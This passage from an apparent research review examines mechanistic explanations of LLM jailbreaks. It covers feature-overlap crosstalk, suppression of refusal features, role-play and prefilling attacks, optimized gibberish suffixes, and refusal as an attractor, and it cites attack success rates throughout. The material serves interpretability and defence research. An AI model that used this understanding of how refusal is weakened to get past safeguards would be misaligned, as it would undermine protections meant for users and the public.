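Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested similar hypotheses on next-token predictions instead of refusal. They searched sparse autoencoder features from two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, for pairs with different meanings but overlapping directions. They compared meanings by having a language model describe each feature and measuring how similar the descriptions were.

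They then added the direction of one feature to the activations and measured whether the predicted tokens became more like those that activate the other feature. The predictions shifted in this way, and the effect grew with the overlap, even after adjusting for the remaining similarity in meaning. Part of this result follows from geometry, since adding a direction with an overlap of 0.4 raises the other feature's readout by 0.4 per unit. The new finding is that this change affected what later layers computed. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

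A second method used gradients to find the direction in which to push the activations. Its effects were about ten times as large but hardly depended on the overlap, so it gives the least support to the prediction that overlaps determine the size of the shift.

In the third method, which is closest to a jailbreak, Gong and colleagues placed short pieces of text that activate one feature in front of an unrelated sentence. They selected the text using the two small models and also tested it on three larger ones. The table gives the share of cases in which tokens of the target type rose into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

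| Target | Model | Text about the target | High-overlap text | Low-overlap text | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Locations | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0% | 31.9% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 48.4% | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
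| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 46.8% | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

High-overlap text beat low-overlap text in seven of the nine rows and random text in all nine, though its lead over random text was at most six percentage points. Gong and colleagues found no clear transfer for several other types of target. So the effect of overlap carries over to larger models in some cases, but it is small compared with the effect of text about the target.

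It is also unclear whether the features in these pairs are unrelated. Gong and colleagues had two language models examine 459,229 overlapping pairs that the two small models shared, and at least one found a plausible association in 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test, a language model compared overlapping pairs with pairs that overlapped much less but were equally similar in meaning. It judged the overlapping pair more closely related 64.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect associations in the training text, like the geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues described. This would also explain why different models share the overlap.

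### Context that changes a recalled fact

*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) showed that a true statement can make a model recall a false fact. GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but it places the tower in Chicago if the prompt first includes a statement that the tower is not in Chicago. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions handled the word "not" somewhat better, but other additions to the prompt still made it answer incorrectly.

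Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21,919 factual statements, each with a true and a false completion. They preceded each statement with a sentence telling the model not to think of the false answer. The model then preferred the false answer significantly more often, and the effect grew when they repeated the sentence up to five times. Words close in meaning to the false answer were enough to mislead a model, so it was not simply copying.

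They explain this with an associative memory, a simplified version of the idea that transformer weights store input-output pairs. Each token stands for a list of m yes-or-no concepts, and the task is to guess a hidden token from context tokens that share most of its concepts. If e_t is the embedding of token t, a one-layer transformer can solve the task with the matrix

W = Σ_t e_t (Σ_u e_u)ᵀ,

where the inner sum runs over the tokens u that differ from t in exactly one concept. Attention averages the context tokens, so the score of t is the share of the context that differs from t in one concept. With enough context tokens, the error can be as small as desired.

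Suppose there are three concepts and the right answer is 000. Four context tokens drawn from 001, 010 and 100 give 000 a score of 1. If someone adds five tokens from 110, 101 and 011, the score of 000 falls to 4/9 and 111 scores highest, with 5/9.

However, the embeddings in this construction are all at right angles to one another, so they do not interfere. The added tokens lead to the wrong answer because they are real evidence for it, and the model weights them regardless of the sentence's meaning. Context can therefore change what an associative memory recalls even when no embeddings overlap. Jiang and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that recall depends on cues, but not that attackers exploit crosstalk.

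Neither study tested refusal, and both used models that are small or several generations old. They therefore do not show whether unrelated text can shift refusal in a current model.

### Suppression of features that support refusal

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, come closer, with experiments on refusal in five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a feedforward layer computes. Each feature s has an output direction d_s, and each feature f has an input direction e_f, so the direct weight from s to f is the overlap d_s·e_f. Swain and Dutta define the suppression of f as the total of its negative inputs,

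Σ |d_s·e_f| a_s, with the sum running over the active features whose overlap with f is below a small negative threshold.

This is the negative part of the crosstalk sum. To find features that matter for refusal, one experiment set each of 50 candidates per model to zero while the model processed harmful requests it normally refuses. Switching off a single feature made a model comply in up to 82.5% of trials.

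They then used an automated attack that rewrites a refused request until the model complies. In the successful rewrites, suppression of the features with the highest combined scores rose two- to fourfold, and their activation fell by up to 80%. Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt also increased compliance, whereas strengthening random features did not.

These results show that other active features can suppress a feature on which refusal depends, as the account requires. But the weights d_s·e_f include both useful connections and accidental interference. In Swain and Dutta's example, a request is reframed as fiction, and features for stories suppress a safety feature. A model could have learned that connection because it is useful. The measure also leaves out positive inputs, so it rises whenever more features are active, even if the positive and negative inputs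 grow equally. The fall in activation is better evidence, although it could partly come from a weaker direct input.

Testing for crosstalk would require separating the useful weights from the accidental interference weights. One option is to compare separately trained copies of a model, because the interference weights differed between the copies of Olah and colleagues' toy network.

### Explanations that need no crosstalk

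Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks, which *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) summarizes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model has learned to do. For example, a model may have learned to refuse a harmful request in ordinary prose but not one that asks for the answer in a data format such as JSON.

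*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) gives a more mechanical example of competing objectives. It reports that some attention heads favour continuing a text while others favour safety, and that strengthening or weakening these heads can move a model between refusing and continuing.

Another explanation, from Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mainly shapes the first tokens of a response, so an attacker who gets the model past those tokens defeats most of the training. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that supplies the opening words of the answer. A readout trained to detect harmful requests gave values just as high (0.91 to 0.98) when the attack succeeded as when the model refused, so the models still represented the requests as harmful when they answered them.

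Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction back during parts of the response. Adding it in the first half raised the refusal rate to 42%, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it only in the second half gave 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the very beginning gave 9%. Refusal therefore depends on the early part of the response, but on more than its first few tokens. Kwon attributes the attack's success to the ordinary tendency of language models to continue from the existing text.

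An intact harm readout is evidence against the idea that crosstalk from irrelevant text hides the harm. Crosstalk could still affect the refusal readout, which can change without the harm readout changing. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

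### Role play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined this separation in four open models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and placed both in the same fictional or professional settings. Average refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99%, depending on the model and the set of requests, and role play reduced them to at most 10%.

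They also measured how strongly the activations distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, scaled so that the strength without role play was 1. When role play overcame refusal, the score was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer began. When the model still refused, the score where the answer began was 0.26 to 0.30. Adding the missing difference back to the activations restored refusal, in some settings completely.

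Simple crosstalk cannot explain this pattern. The role-play text is the same for both requests in a pair, so it would add the same crosstalk to both readouts and leave the difference between them unchanged. A threshold could remove the difference if the crosstalk pushed both readouts below it. But role play could also make attention carry less information about harm from the request to the start of the answer.

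The scenario and the instructions for the answer also had larger effects together than alone. When the prompt already contained the instructions, adding a scenario raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect. Here, a few components that respond to the scenario account for much of the result, whereas Premise 4 describes many small contributions from unrelated features.

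### Meaningless text

Some jailbreaks use strings of tokens that look like gibberish. An optimization method chooses each token only for its effect on the model's output, so it can exploit any overlap between representations, including overlap that serves no purpose. These attacks fit the crosstalk account better than role play or persuasion, which work through the meaning of the text, and they are also the jailbreaks that most resemble adversarial images.

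A later version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) weakens this contrast. It compared 26 types of jailbreak and calculated the average change that each effective type made to the activations at the end of the prompt. In four models that are easy to jailbreak, these changes had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting the change for one type also stopped most successful jailbreaks of other types. In three models, subtracting the change calculated from meaningless text stopped all the tested jailbreaks, including those that used ordinary language.

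However, different jailbreaks may cause similar changes in activations at the end of the prompt through different mechanisms, because every successful jailbreak has to prevent refusal. Ball and colleagues measured these changes, but not how individual tokens produced them.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether a weaker harm readout explains why jailbreaks succeed. Most jailbreaks lowered the readout, but those that lowered it most were not the most successful. When they removed the harm direction from the changes before subtracting them, 48% of the jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B still succeeded, compared with 2% when they subtracted the unmodified changes. On MPT 7B, the figure rose only from 5% to 7%. Suppressing the harm readout is therefore an important mechanism in some models, but not the only one.

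Meaningless text can also work without crosstalk on the refusal readout. Chowdhury and colleagues note that earlier work found that such text suppresses the refusal direction and redirects attention in heads that contribute to refusal. If those heads attend less to the request, the refusal signal a_R falls even if no other features cancel it. Some optimization methods also search for text that makes a particular first token more likely, which would exploit shallow safety training directly. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a more general reason why added text helps, reporting that extra tokens can expose directions along which a model moves from refusal to compliance.

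The sparse autoencoders that Saiyed and colleagues inserted into language models made optimized text less effective, but less crosstalk is only one possible reason.

Transfer of jailbreaks between models is also ambiguous evidence. Gong and colleagues mention an optimized text from 2023 that worked on several commercial chatbots as well as open models. Models with similar overlaps should share such weaknesses, but models that learned the same kinds of features or received equally shallow safety training should share them too. A better test would measure how similar the overlaps are in many pairs of models and check whether that similarity predicts transfer after adjusting for similar training.

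### Refusal as an attractor

Researchers sometimes describe refusal and compliance as two basins, with a jailbreak moving the model from one to the other. The term "basin" has an exact meaning in a Hopfield network because the network repeats the same update until its state stops changing. A transformer has two possible counterparts to this repeated update. One is the passage of activations through successive layers, although each layer has different weights and acts only once per token. The other is text generation, in which each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

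To show that refusal is an attractor, researchers would have to disturb a refusing model and test whether it returns to refusal. They would also need to measure the smallest disturbance that prevents its return, both in random directions and in the worst direction. If jailbreaks cross the boundary of this attractor's basin, the size of that disturbance should predict which requests are easiest to jailbreak.

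Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved language model activations along circles around the origin and measured how much a few layers spread neighbouring points apart. Activations from real text lay in regions where the layers spread points only a little, separated by barriers where they spread them more. Artificial activations with similar statistics mostly lacked such barriers between them.

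In Llama 3 8B, Finlayson and colleagues found two regions along the refusal direction where nearby points spread apart less than in the surroundings. One contained activations from a refused request and the other contained activations from an answered request. When they moved the activation for the first token of an answer to a harmless question into the refusal region, the model refused, and the activations for later tokens mostly fell in that region too. This suggests that refusal can sustain itself once it has begun, but they showed it only on example requests and did not test jailbreaks. The regions may also not be attractors, which have to bring points together, because points in a region with relatively little spreading can still move apart.

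Steering a model from English to Chinese gives stronger evidence. Adjusting each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese region worked better than the best fixed push. On text from outside Wikipedia, it reduced the share of tokens that were clearly not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%. The regions therefore help to predict behaviour, at least for languages.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that models resist small changes to their activations, but less so along the direction of a single feature than along a mixture of two. We would expect this if later layers filter out interference but let real features through. Such filtering would protect a model against weak crosstalk spread over many features, but less so once the crosstalk had added up to a large change along the refusal direction.

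*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) assumes a safe and an unsafe basin and fits the success rates of repeated attacks well, but this fit does not show that the basins exist in the activations.

Ball and colleagues came closest to measuring a return to refusal when they subtracted random vectors of the same length as their jailbreak vectors. This stopped 29% to 43% of previously successful jailbreaks in the four models that are easy to jailbreak, so the compliant state was not very stable against disturbances of this size. However, some of the disturbed models gave answers that no longer addressed the question, so they had not necessarily returned to refusal.

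Kwon's attack tests the opposite case by supplying the first words of the model's answer. A model with a strong attractor at refusal should return to refusing, but the models usually continued to comply. Either those words carried the model into another basin, or it was simply continuing the text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary how much of the answer the attacker supplies and measure whether the model's recovery stops abruptly, as it would at a basin boundary, or declines gradually.
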